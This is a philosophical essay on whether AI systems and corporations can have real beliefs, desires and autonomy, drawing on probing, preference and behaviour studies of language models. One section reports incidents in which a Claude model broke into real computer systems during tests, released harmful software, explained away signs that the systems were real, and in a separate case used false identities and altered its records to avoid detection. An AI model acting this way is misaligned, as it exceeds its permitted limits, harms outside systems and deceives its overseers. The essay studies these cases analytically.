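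Thermostats need a different answer. In *Artificial Moral Patients* (2021), Nye and Yoldas asked when we could owe it to an AI system not to harm it, which they thought would require the system to have a mental life. They proposed that real beliefs and goals must be systematically flexible, meaning that each representation must be able to combine with a wide variety of goals and other representations to produce many different kinds of behaviour. A thermostat fails this condition because its one representation combines with one goal to flip one switch.

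Nye and Yoldas also exclude chess programs. A person who knows what it is to move or capture a piece can use the same ideas when packing a suitcase or playing tag, but a chess program uses its states only for chess. Nye and Yoldas conclude that nothing about the program itself makes those states about chess pieces, and that we describe them that way because of how we use the program.

If a war happened to follow the rules of chess exactly, a general could use a chess program to direct the troops without changing a line of code. States that we took to be about bishops would then guide the movements of cavalry. This is a much more complicated version of the soft-drink machine in Panama. So a system can have thousands of internal states that affect one another, and their organisation can still leave open what any of them is about.

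### What the states are about

According to Pettit, a group's judgments get their content from the words its members use to express them, which already have definite meanings. This is plausible for a court, but it means that the court's judgments get their content from the people in it, which Searle would call derived intentionality. The explanation also doesn't work for Robotron, which has no human members to supply the words.

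Nye and Yoldas use success semantics, a theory that J. T. Whyte developed in two papers in 1990 and 1991. According to this theory, we can tell what a belief is about by asking what would have to be true for actions based on it to succeed. Suppose Mary wants exactly one desk in her room, and she is in a state that leads her to refuse a friend's offer of a desk. Refusing gets her what she wants if there is already a desk in the room. So this state is, at least in part, a belief that the room already has a desk.

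More generally, a state represents that P if it tends to combine with the system's goals to cause behaviour that would achieve those goals if P were true. Since people act on many beliefs at once, Whyte starts with whole sets of beliefs and works out the conditions under which actions based on each set would succeed. The content of a single belief is then what the success conditions of all the sets containing it have in common.

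The late mark shows why flexibility matters here. The mark causes the warehouse program to order extra stock from somewhere closer, which keeps the shelves full if Tuesday's delivery is late. But this also works if the supplier has cancelled the delivery or thieves have emptied the lorry. As long as the program uses the mark only for reordering, its success gives us no reason to interpret the mark as "late" rather than "not coming". With each new use, fewer interpretations fit. For example, if the program also uses the mark to decide whether to keep a loading bay free, "late" fits better, because keeping the bay free makes sense for a late lorry but wastes the bay if the lorry isn't coming.

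This explains beliefs in terms of goals, so it needs an account of goals. On Whyte's theory, a state is a goal for some outcome if it tends to combine with the system's representations to cause behaviour that would bring about the outcome if those representations were accurate. This is circular, because it explains goals in terms of representations. Whyte avoids the circularity with "basic" goals, which we can identify without knowing what the system believes. When a basic goal is satisfied, it stops influencing behaviour, and the system becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to its satisfaction the next time the goal is active. Someone with a craving for the taste of cherries stops looking for them after eating some, and will probably go back to the same bowl next time. A punch in the stomach might also end the craving, but it wouldn't satisfy it, because the person wouldn't become more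 likely to seek a punch the next time they had the craving.

The warehouse program has no basic goals in this sense. Full shelves stop it from ordering, but its rules never change, so it learns nothing from this. A program that learned which suppliers to use from how well its earlier orders had worked would be a better candidate.

Even then, it would be hard to say what the program's goal was. It gets information about the shelves only through stock scanners. Full shelves, together with a scanner reading of "full", end its ordering and strengthen whatever it did beforehand. We could say that it wants full shelves or a certain reading, and Whyte's account of basic goals doesn't seem to settle which. The cherry example hides this problem because the goal there is itself a kind of experience.

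Flexibility may again help show what the program wants. Suppose a scanner jams and reports full shelves when they are empty. If the program has other evidence that the scanner is wrong, such as a pile of unfilled customer orders, it could ignore the reading and send someone to look. That would make sense if it wanted full shelves, but not if it only wanted the scanner to report them. Even then, it might want customers to receive their orders, and care about full shelves only as a means to that. Perhaps no amount of flexibility would settle exactly what it wants, but people's desires are also vague in this way, and we don't conclude that people have none. For a system to have desires, it seems enough that its own workings rule out most of the interpretations an outsider could impose on it, which the chess program's workings don't do.

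Nye and Yoldas think that vertebrates, octopuses, bees and spiders all qualify. In 2021 they thought it extremely unlikely that any AI system did, because the systems of the time each handled a fairly narrow range of tasks. General-purpose AI systems have since made that reason much weaker. But their account also requires the same internal representations to be at work across the tasks.

The functional view also changes what French would have to show about corporations. Danley's complaint about official charts becomes more serious, because only a company's actual decision process could count as having beliefs. If the warehouse firm's cost reports actually lead to its decisions across many parts of the business, the firm has a good claim to believe what the reports contain. If bribes produced the same decisions, the firm has no such claim, so the weak reading of Werhane's objection stands.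 The strong reading is false if functionalism is true and Robotron's machines have the right internal states, and Werhane's description doesn't rule out that they do.

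## What evidence shows about beliefs and desires in current AI systems

Robotron is imaginary, and Werhane never described how its machines work, so nobody can look inside one for beliefs. Researchers can look inside language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model is a large network of simple calculating units. Its developers train it first to predict the next piece of a text, and then to give answers that people rate highly. If the warehouse used a language model, the model might write "I think Tuesday's delivery is late, and I want to help." This is very weak evidence that it thinks or wants anything, because it learned to write from an enormous amount of text in which people say such things.

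What counts as better evidence depends on which view of real intention is right. Dennett would look for reliable predictions, and a functionalist for the right internal states. Searle and Velasquez would ask for evidence of consciousness. None of the studies below looked for evidence of consciousness, so even the most favourable results wouldn't satisfy them.

### Who people say has a mind

Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, gave 513 people in the United States a short story about a potato farm. Jarvis, who manages the fields, uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting company, or a robot with artificial intelligence "who can take his own decisions". In some versions Jarvis knew about the pollution, and in others he didn't. The ending also varied: either a dry season left many people ill, or heavy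 rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody got hurt.

Participants then rated how far they agreed that Jarvis knew he would pollute the water, and that he wanted to. Their ratings differed little whether Jarvis was a person, a company or a robot. Stuart and Kneer expected people to be more hesitant about the robot, so they also offered more cautious wordings, such as "knew" in quotation marks and "had information". Participants didn't favour these for the robot any more than for the person. This suggests that people who say a robot knows something don't think they are using an analogy. Velasquez could reply that they mean it literally but are wrong.

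However, many participants had already read in the story that Jarvis knew, and they may simply have accepted this as part of the fiction. The story didn't mention what Jarvis wanted, and on average participants disagreed that he wanted to pollute the water, whichever version of Jarvis they had read about. So the equal ratings for desire mostly show that participants were equally unwilling to ascribe this desire to any version of Jarvis.

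Oddly, when the robot had known about the pollution, participants blamed it less if people fell ill than if nobody did. They also seemed less sure that it had known, although this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Whether people later fell ill can't affect what the robot knew when it spread the fertiliser. Stuart and Kneer suggest that when someone has been harmed, people look for a human to hold responsible. If so, people's views about what a robot knows depend partly on whom they want to blame.

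Long and colleagues warn that people both see minds where there are none and miss minds that are there. Stuart and Kneer agree that their experiment can't show whether robots really deserve blame. It also wouldn't establish real intention under any of the three views. Even Dennett asks whether ascribing beliefs leads to good predictions, not whether people like ascribing them.

### One belief behind many answers

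If a doctor thinks a patient probably has kidney disease, this one belief affects the probability she quotes, whether she orders a test, and what bets she would accept. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked whether the same is true of language models. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three tasks: assessing patients for kidney disease, guessing who was secretly the werewolf in transcripts of a party game, and predicting which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

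Each model answered 16 separate questions about every case. Three asked how likely something was, and the other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to test the patient. Many of the decisions were the same problem in different words. In one version, the model was told to act if the probability was above one in three. In another, missing a case was twice as bad as a false alarm. In a third, the model could take a bet that would win two points if the event happened and lose one if it didn't. Anyone who simply wanted the best expected result would use the same probability threshold in all three.

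Smolin and Wilder supposed that for each case the language model had a single degree of belief, *z*, between 0 and 1. They couldn't observe *z*, but they assumed that it affected each decision in this way:

log-odds of acting = α + β × log-odds of *z*

The log-odds of a probability *p* is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). Because β has to be positive, a stronger belief always makes acting more likely. Together, α and β determine how strong the belief must be before the language model is more likely to act than not. Smolin and Wilder estimated *z* from the answers to some of the questions and used it to predict the rest.

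For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of answers in the right order roughly 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions were still good when Smolin and Wilder fitted the equation to two of the areas and applied it to the third. Allowing *z* to be two numbers instead of one did not detectably improve them. With the best models, just asking for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive benefit of asking all the other questions. Weaker models were much less predictable, and often needed a higher probability before they would act if the problem was phrased as a bet. In *The MASK Benchmark*, a 2025 test of whether models lie, larger models' answers about what they believe likewise passed consistency checks more often.

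Dennett says belief consists of this kind of pattern, although this one covers a narrow range of behaviour. A spreadsheet that estimated each patient's risk and compared it with a threshold would answer the kidney questions perfectly. But it couldn't play Werewolf, so the capable models are well above the spreadsheet and the thermostat on Dennett's scale.

A functionalist should be more cautious, because Smolin and Wilder didn't look inside the models, and *z*, a number in their equation, may not match anything in the network. They accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that the models believe anything.

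### Looking for belief inside a model

A language model turns each word, or part of a word, into a long list of numbers. It passes these lists through many layers of calculation, which combine information from different parts of the text, then gives a probability for each possible next word. After "New Orleans is in", for example, "Louisiana" should get a high probability. Researchers can record the numbers at any layer and train a separate, much simpler program, called a probe, to tell from them alone whether the model was processing a true or false sentence. This is like trying to tell from a brain scan whether someone believes what they are reading.

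In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) reject some critics' claim that a language model can't believe anything because it only predicts words. They argue that this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, and tracking the truth helped them do that. Tracking the truth might also help a model predict text. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for calling an internal state a belief, and a state can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

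The state must have **accuracy**, meaning that what the probe reads from it is mostly true where we would expect the model to know the answer. Otherwise the state couldn't help explain why the model does so well. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell built probes that met this condition on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France". But when Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences containing "not" to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40 and 60%. The probes had apparently detected something other than truth that correlated with it in the original sentences.

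**Coherence** requires a probe's readings to fit together. If the model believes that the cup is to the right of the dog, it should also believe that the dog is to the left of the cup, and disbelieve that the dog is not to the left of the cup. Coherence isn't enough by itself, because a probe that detected what most Westerners believe, instead of what the model believes, would also give fairly coherent readings.

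**Uniformity** requires the same method of reading a model's beliefs to work across different subjects, such as cities and numbers. Marks and Tegmark found some evidence against this in 2023, since models seemed to represent truth differently in positive and negative statements even when both were about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein want uniformity partly because it would let people use a probe on subjects where they don't already know the answers. That is a good reason to hope for uniformity, but it doesn't show that beliefs must be uniform, since a person's brain might store beliefs about faces quite differently from beliefs about arithmetic.

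The last condition is **use**, meaning that the model has to rely on the state to work out what to write. Suppose someone asks a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out in the rain. If researchers alter the state that seems to represent "umbrellas keep people dry" so that it represents this as false, the model should start recommending the newspaper. Marks and Tegmark ran a simpler test, in which they altered the states that seemed to represent truth and checked whether the model still classified statements correctly.

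Functionalists care most about whether a model uses a piece of information, because a probe can find information that the model never uses. Similarly, a doctor can estimate someone's age from an X-ray even though bones have no beliefs about age.

*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) applies the four conditions to states that seem to represent emotions. The evidence is strongest for use, because altering these states changes behaviour systematically. It is only partial for coherence and doesn't yet establish uniformity. Accuracy doesn't apply, since emotions aren't true or false, though one can ask whether they suit the situation. The results concern emotions rather than beliefs, but they show that a state can meet the condition of use while its place in the rest of the system is unclear. Such a state wouldn't satisfy Nye and Yoldas, who require the same representation to be used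 in many kinds of task.

The best evidence for a functionalist would combine the two methods. If researchers found an internal state that matched Smolin and Wilder's *z*, and altering it shifted all 16 answers together for both patients and werewolves, a functionalist would find it hard to deny that the state was a belief.

### What models choose

Desires are harder to test for. One can learn what a person wants by offering them money, but a language model can't receive any, and it isn't clear that it would care if it could. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) instead wrote 500 descriptions of imaginary outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. They asked about each pair in both orders, since a model might just tend to pick whichever option came first.

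They then gave each outcome an average score, μ, and a spread, σ, and looked for the scores that best fitted the choices. According to their formula, the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

Φ((μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) / √(σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>y</sub>²))

where Φ converts the gap between the scores into a probability, which is one half if the averages are equal. No set of scores will fit well if the choices keep going in circles, with the parrot beating a kayak, the kayak beating a holiday and the holiday beating the parrot.

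The scores matched the choices of larger models more closely. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes formed a circle, in which the model preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire in a certain museum, and the largest models named their highest-scoring option more than 60% of the time. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though it might deny this if asked directly.

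One objection is that the models had to answer "A" or "B". Most people forced to choose between two things would also pick one, even if they wanted neither. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compares the values that models endorse in the abstract with their choices in more detailed scenarios. When models could answer "depends" or "equal preference" in the scenarios, many consistently did, and the correlation between values and choices fell to about zero or below. But when they could give neutral answers to the abstract questions, the correlation rose substantially. This suggests that models have some fairly firm preferences, and that forced choices mix these with answers that are little more than guesses.

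Wording may also affect the choices. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) tests for this by, for example, changing how a question describes a treatment programme that saves 100 people. Economic experiments in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) suggest that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable but their strength isn't, and that this instability shows only when the model is nearly indifferent. People are also easiest to sway when they don't much mind either way, so some sensitivity to wording doesn't show that a model has no desires.

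Mazeika and colleagues also trained probes that could recover an outcome's score from a model's internal states, and the probes worked better on larger models. This shows only that the information is present in those states. A functionalist would also need to know whether the model uses it for anything other than answering questions about its preferences.

### Whether the preferences do anything

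Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. In one experiment, models chose whether to convert 20 or 40 temperatures to Celsius, or whether to write a shorter or longer list of crossword clues. Models were usually more likely to choose the shorter option when the work was dull than when it was creative, even when the dull and creative tasks required the same amount of writing. The difference was greater in more capable models. In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer, and all 20 tended to avoid questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome.

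More capable models also had fewer circular preferences over questions. The evidence was weaker for a set of professional tasks, where the trend largely disappeared once Wang and colleagues left out models that strongly favored options in a particular position.

Nearly every model's favourite questions were "leisure" questions, which the researchers created by telling models to write whatever they liked and then working backwards to questions that would produce similar writing. The models' preference for these questions was often very strong, but it may show only that they easily produce the text the questions ask for, since they tend to write that sort of text anyway. Their aversion to tedium is harder to explain this way. As Wang and colleagues point out, AI companies have no obvious reason to train models to avoid boring work, since many customers want models to do it.

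Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models would work harder for something they seemed to want. They first had seven models choose between outcomes, such as saving the lives of people from various countries, and the resulting scores predicted 94% of further choices. They then told each model that it was competing to write the best essay, grant proposal, incident report or translation, and that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if it won. Other models judged the writing without knowing which outcome was on offer.

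The judges preferred a model's work for an outcome it had ranked highly over its work for one it had ranked low 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives didn't produce better work than offering no prize. The models were capable of doing better, since adding a plea for effort produced work that the judges preferred 77% of the time. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that these rankings aren't desires of the kind that motivate people and animals.

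When the prize was something harmful, the models' work got worse, and the judges preferred it only 40% of the time to work done for no stated prize. This makes it less likely that the models treated the sponsor as fiction, which could have explained why they didn't write better essays for outcomes they ranked highly. Even someone who badly wants to save lives won't write a better essay if they think the sponsor is made up. Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful causes that developers had probably trained the models to oppose, so the models may have something like an aversion to helping with harm that affects both their choices and how well they write, while their rankings of other outcomes affect only their choices.

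This doesn't refute Wang and colleagues, who studied preferences between tasks. A person can prefer crosswords to sorting without working any harder for a favourite charity. But both studies matter for deciding what to call a desire. If we say that a model wants to save lives, then on Dennett's view we should be able to predict more than its answers to questions about saving lives. In Zhou and Ackerman's experiment we couldn't, though they didn't test the most advanced models. A functionalist would also expect a real goal to affect many kinds of behaviour. The aversions to tedium and to harm are better candidates for desires than the ranking of countries, but none of these studies traced either aversion to an internal state.

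### The model or the character

Even if a chatbot has a desire, it isn't obvious whether the desire belongs to the language model or to the character it writes as. Developers train the model to write as a helpful assistant, but it can also write as a pirate or a senator. An actor playing Hamlet doesn't want to kill the king, and perhaps the model doesn't want to help us either.

Mazeika and colleagues compared models' political preferences with those of American politicians. To represent the politicians, they had one model, Llama 3.3, answer as each of them would, and calculated scores for each. These answers don't show that Llama wants what each politician wants. A set of consistent choices can therefore belong to a character, and we need more evidence to show that the assistant's choices are different.

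Wang and colleagues cite recent research in which models mostly behave like the character they are imitating. They think aversion to tedium doesn't fit the character of a helpful assistant, but the model built that character from human writing, and human assistants get bored too. In Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, changing the role the model was given made more difference than changing the prize. When the model was told it was a "world-class" essayist or translator instead of a "skilled" one, judges preferred its work 61% of the time.

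Thousands of people can talk to the same model at once, and each conversation may go differently, which raises the question of whether a belief belongs to the model or to one conversation. Smolin and Wilder had two models think through a case several times, producing different reasoning each time, and repeatedly asked for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers about a given case came from which piece of reasoning the model had written first. Answers given after one piece of reasoning usually still helped somewhat in predicting answers given after another, but less than in predicting other answers given after the same piece. This suggests that some of what we might call a model's beliefs belong to the network and others to a single conversation.

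On Dennett's view, we can ascribe beliefs to the network or to the assistant character it plays, whichever gives the best predictions, and the answer may vary with what we want to predict. A functionalist has to find out which internal states guide the behavior. If the same states guide the network whatever part it is playing, they belong to the network. If they guide it only when it writes as the assistant, they more plausibly belong to the assistant. Smolin and Wilder compared lines of reasoning, not characters, so their experiment doesn't settle this.

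### A test that turned out to be real

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, describes four incidents in which the company's Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. Their instructions said that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had left the models online. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 put harmful software in a public collection, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model's written reasoning kept describing the internet as part of the simulation.

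If Mythos 5 really believed its target was a practice one, then on Davidson's account its action was intentional as an attack on a practice target but unintentional as an attack on a real one, just as the man in his example flips a light switch intentionally but alerts a prowler unintentionally. Anthropic said something like this in July, but has since decided that it drew overly strong conclusions about what Claude believed from what Claude said it believed.

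Anthropic's researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own. The copies judged that 79% of the evidence probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly treated new evidence as coming from real systems after only about 1% of its actions. So the model could recognise signs that the systems were real, but something about the situation led it to explain them away.

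The researchers also re-ran parts of the incident, adding stronger signs that the internet was real when the model was about to commit to releasing the software. The model then acknowledged in its reasoning that the internet might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about as often as before. This is like Davidson's problem of telling which of two reasons someone acted on. If the model acted because it believed the target was simulated, weakening that belief should have made it act less often.

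However, when the researchers added a blunt statement that the system was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never released the software by the original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated alternative. So whether the target was real did matter to some extent. Perhaps the model was like a reckless person who fires a gun they suspect is loaded, but wouldn't if they were certain. Or perhaps it had no settled belief, and the blunt statement worked more like an order to stop.

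Another experiment gives some support to the second explanation. A reminder to stay within the limits of the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of runs when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when the model had taken three turns in between. A person who had just agreed to leave strangers' computers alone wouldn't normally need reminding so soon. Predicting what the model would do required knowing what it had learned, what it was trying to achieve, and how recently it had read the reminder. Relying on that last fact is more like taking Dennett's design stance than his intentional stance.

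A functionalist might find stronger evidence of belief in another of the incidents. An unreleased research model broke into outside systems, then recognised the name of a real company and stopped. When Anthropic reran this moment many times, the model stopped in only 5.5% of runs. It never stopped if the researchers replaced the name with a fictional one, and it always stopped if they inserted a statement into its reasoning that the situation was real. So a representation of the target as real could change what the model did, in the direction one would expect from its content, but it did so reliably only when the researchers wrote it explicitly into the model's reasoning.

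Anthropic also used a tool that turns a model's internal activity into English descriptions. Mythos 5's reasoning referred to a simulation at 234 of its actions. At 44 of these, the tool's descriptions indicated that something was real. If the tool is right, the model's internal states sometimes contradicted its written reasoning. But the tool can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats this as weak evidence. The model's own answers are also inconclusive. It admitted possible harm in 27% of its answers when the researchers said that the operators wouldn't read them, and in 13% otherwise.

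Fourie describes a separate case from the UK AI Security Institute's testing of Mythos 5. The model invented false identities to get harmful code approved, and when someone challenged it, it altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Such behaviour is hard to predict without supposing that the model represents what other people will think, so Dennett would have good reason to ascribe beliefs to it. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its own four cases.

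Copies of Mythos 5 may have differed in what they believed about the internet. The copies that saw the evidence piece by piece had the same network as the copy that released the software, and they mostly judged the evidence to be real. If any of them had beliefs, the copy that released the software may have had a false one that the others didn't share.

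## Whether goals set by designers can be a machine's own

Suppose the warehouse firm buys a new ordering program that has whatever internal states real beliefs and desires require. It really wants full shelves, but only because its designers built it to want them. One might say the goal still belongs to the designers and the program merely works towards it. Werhane makes a similar claim about corporations when she compares them to things that move only when others pull their strings.

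### Working alone and governing oneself

Engineers call a machine autonomous if it can work without an operator. Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, describe such a machine as one that perceives its surroundings, learns from experience and acts without outside control. This kind of autonomy comes in degrees. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes five levels and points out that developers can choose the level without changing the system's capabilities. For example, the firm could make the program ask a manager to approve every order or let it order by itself, and the program's goal would be the same either way.

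Philosophers usually use "autonomy" to mean self-government. Hakli and Mäkelä quote Gerald Dworkin's definition, on which an autonomous being can reflect critically on its desires and either identify with them or change them in light of its higher-order values. A car's ability to drive without a human driver does not show that it can do this.

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's definition of autonomy is somewhere in between. In a passage quoted in *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), they say an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of its own perception and learning. By this standard, a program that finds out for itself which suppliers are reliable is more autonomous than one that looks them up in a list its designers provided. But a program could learn everything it knows about suppliers and still have a goal its designers chose.

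### Who pulls the strings

Werhane's best argument was that a corporation can't act independently of the people who act for it. The warehouse firm couldn't sign a lease or answer a letter if all its staff walked out, whereas the program would go on ordering stock even after its designers had all retired. So the argument, as it stands, doesn't apply to machines.

Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, illustrate the difference with a program that approves mortgages. A racist programmer writes it, and its decisions follow a racist pattern. The programmer later gives up his racist beliefs, but the program's decisions still follow the same pattern. Bhargava and Velasquez think that if all the members of a racist organisation gave up their racist beliefs, the organisation would change too, because they would begin to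 remove its racist policies.

Although Velasquez held that companies have intentions only in an as-if sense, he and Bhargava grant here, for the sake of argument, that companies have real ones. They argue that companies are still a poor model for thinking about whether machines are responsible, because many of the usual reasons for and against blaming a company depend on the people in it. Pettit thinks that blaming a company encourages its shareholders to keep a check on the board, but the parts of a machine can't respond to blame in this way. Critics object that punishing a company hurts innocent employees, but this objection doesn't apply to a machine, which has no employees.

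Bhargava and Velasquez also think that a company nearly always has an excuse. It can act only through its members, who also supply its beliefs and desires. In this way it resembles someone whose brain an evil neuroscientist has altered to make them commit a crime. A machine that acts by itself doesn't have this excuse. They conclude that arguing directly that machines are responsible may be easier than arguing from the case of companies, but they leave open whether any machine is responsible.

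The contrast is less sharp than the mortgage example suggests. A bank's staff could all give up their racist beliefs without noticing that the bank still rejects the same people under an old rule about postcodes. People also stay involved with machines after designing them. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, discusses Sven Nyholm's view that we should see robots as collaborating with the humans who start, supervise and manage them, and not as acting on their own. List replies that a system that acts only when prompted may be like a hibernating animal, whose agency is dormant part of the time.

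*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) makes this continuing involvement the test of autonomy. If an owner can still revoke or override an agent's goals, the agent is acting for the owner. If nobody keeps that authority, the agent is autonomous, even if someone else wrote its goals. This is a sensible way to find out who is in charge, but not whose goals they are. Suppose the firm goes bankrupt and everyone forgets about the program, which keeps running on a rented server. By this test, the program would become autonomous when the last person with the password left, even though its goals and the reasons it has them would be the same as before.

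### Design as manipulation

A defender of the dependence argument can say that designers don't need to intervene later if they settled at the start what the machine would want. Courtenage (2023) argues this way in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*. He grants that machines could have states that work as beliefs and desires, and even a concept of harm, but denies that they have the control over their choices that responsibility requires.

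Courtenage distinguishes limiting what someone can do from interfering with how they choose. Suppose Xavier wants Zoe to suffer, and secretly makes sure that Yusuf can only do things that hurt her. Yusuf decides to steal her identity and empty her bank account. He may still be responsible, because this may be exactly what he wanted to do. But suppose Xavier instead manipulates Yusuf's beliefs and desires so that he can't even conceive of leaving Zoe alone. Yusuf still does what he wants, and feels no pressure from anyone, but he isn't responsible. The philosopher Robert Kane calls this kind of manipulation covert nonconstraining control.

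According to Courtenage, designing a machine has the same effect as covertly manipulating a person. People build machines to achieve certain goals, and they would have no reason to rely on a machine that wasn't designed to pursue those goals. A program that classifies faces can't stop on the grounds that it disagrees with the method. The machine is therefore permanently in the position of a manipulated person, and is excused for the same reason.

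People design companies too, but Courtenage makes an exception for them. A company's members have beliefs and desires that its founders didn't give them, and they can act on these to rewrite its policies. Courtenage thinks manipulation excuses an agent only when it is total, and a company's members prevent the manipulation of the company from being total.

Bhargava and Velasquez excuse a company because it acts through people, while Courtenage holds it responsible for the same reason. Courtenage is asking about independence from the company's founders, and Bhargava and Velasquez about independence from its current members. Courtenage shows how a company can escape its founders' control, but only by coming under its current members' control, and Bhargava and Velasquez would say that it still isn't governing itself.

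Courtenage considers whether a machine could escape its design by choosing at random or by rewriting its own code. He answers that the design would include the instruction to follow the random result, whereas a person who rolls dice has decided to follow them. He also argues that a machine that rewrote itself would be judging its design by standards that came from the design. The problem with the second answer is that it also applies to people, who often criticise their upbringing by standards they learned from it.

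Courtenage takes the possibility of a very general design more seriously. Engineers might tell a robot only to make people happy by being happy itself, and leave it to learn how. He thinks the designers' influence may at some point be too weak to excuse the machine, as a teacher's influence may be too weak to excuse a pupil, but he doesn't say where that point is.

An instruction's generality seems to be a poor measure of how much control it gives. A cult might teach its members only to please the leader and leave them to work out the details, yet it would control them much more tightly than an employer with a hundred-page manual controls its staff.

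### Genes, upbringing and brainwashing

One reply to Courtenage is that people don't choose their genes or upbringing either. List points out that nobody could have free will if it required control over everything that shaped their personality and preferences, and that judges don't require that control when they decide whether someone is responsible for a crime.

Hakli and Mäkelä answer that this depends on the kind of history an agent has. They rely on an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and loves it. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but, after years of careful reflection, values many things above philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann, so he hires brainwashers to give Beth Ann's values and remove any that compete with them. Beth now enjoys working all day, and if she reflected on her priorities,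 she would reach the same conclusions as Ann. Mele thinks that only Ann is autonomous, although the two are now psychologically alike in every relevant way.

Hakli and Mäkelä think that engineering a robot is more like what happened to Beth than like growing up. They say that even if engineers could give a robot consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on its values, it wouldn't be morally responsible, because engineers gave it its character.

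Yet even if Mele is right, Beth really loves philosophy after the brainwashing, which is why the dean's plan works. So the comparison with manipulation could show that a machine's desires aren't its own, but not that it has none. It doesn't support the strong reading of Werhane's objection, on which neither Robotron nor any ordinary corporation has beliefs or desires.

The brainwashers destroyed values that Beth already had, but a new robot has none to destroy. Mele addresses this difference by imagining a devil who creates an agent with certain desires. Mele counts those desires as compelled if the agent can't get rid of them or do anything that would enable it to. Hakli and Mäkelä contrast this agent with a soldier's son who takes on his father's values, becomes a mercenary, and later gives it all up to be a peace activist. They think a robot could never give up the most basic desires that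 its engineers gave it.

However, people have desires like this too. Many parents never chose to care about their children and couldn't stop if they tried. It would be strange to conclude that this love isn't really theirs. Hakli and Mäkelä can't reply that evolution, unlike an engineer, had no intentions, because they accept that a desire can be compelled even if no agent caused it.

Derk Pereboom uses four cases to argue that someone whose actions are settled by earlier causes is no more responsible for them than someone who is manipulated. In each, Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons. In the first, neuroscientists control his reasoning from moment to moment. In the second, they programmed him at the start of his life and then left him alone. In the third, his family and community trained him strictly when he was too young to resist. In the fourth, he grew up normally, but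 earlier causes settled everything he would do. Pereboom thinks Plum clearly isn't responsible in the first case, and that no difference between one case and the next is enough to make him responsible. A machine's designers are like the neuroscientists in the second case, and an operator with a remote control is like those in the first.

Someone who is sure that people with ordinary upbringings are responsible could also reverse the argument and conclude that Plum is responsible in the second case. Another of Mele's examples makes this conclusion more tempting. A goddess puts together a fertilised egg so that it will grow into a man who does a certain thing thirty years later, and she never interferes again. If the same egg had formed by chance, he would have lived the same life. It is hard to see why the goddess's involvement should stop his goals from being his own.

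*Artificial Moral Agency*, a thesis that discusses both philosophers' examples, tries to explain why. It proposes that an agent does something autonomously only if the "causal source" of the action isn't something another agent did. The causal source is the earlier cause with the most stable connection to the action. If the warehouse program's designers typed in a target stock level, their choice is probably the causal source of its orders, because the program would still order up to that level with a different supplier or building, but not if they had typed in a different target. A woman's love of gardening may depend on her parents, a neighbour's remark and a rented house with a garden, but no single person's action has such a stable connection to it. The thesis concludes that design usually undermines autonomy, but that designers could avoid this by leaving enough to chance or to a process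 like evolution.

This identifies a difference between most machines and most people, but it has odd results. If a mother taught her son to be honest so effectively that her teaching was the causal source of his honest acts, he wouldn't be autonomous when he told the truth. And if two programs were identical, but one got its concern for customers from a designer and the other got it from a random process, only the second could be autonomous when it acted on that concern. Yet getting the concern at random doesn't seem to give the second program any more control over itself than the first has.

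### Endorsing a desire

For Harry Frankfurt, whether a desire is a person's own depends on what the person thinks of it now, not on where it came from. In a 1971 paper, he compared two drug addicts. One hates his craving and wishes it didn't move him to act. When he gives in, he feels that a force other than himself made him do it. The other is glad to be an addict and would try to bring his craving back if it began to fade. Both really want the drug, but only the second has made the desire his own by endorsing it. Frankfurt thought that animals and very young children have desires without caring which of them they act on.

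Long and colleagues include this idea in their account of robust agency, which has three levels. An intentional agent has beliefs, desires and intentions that together turn what it perceives into action. A reflective agent can also accept or reject its own beliefs, desires and intentions. Long and colleagues say that desires become ours in a new sense when we endorse them in this way. A rational agent can also consider whether its attitudes and actions are justified, and adopt principles as rules of conduct.

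An ordering program at the first level would only want full shelves. At the second, it might notice that it cares more about full shelves than about avoiding food waste, and wish that it didn't. At the third, it might judge that the waste is a good reason to order less, and make this a rule.

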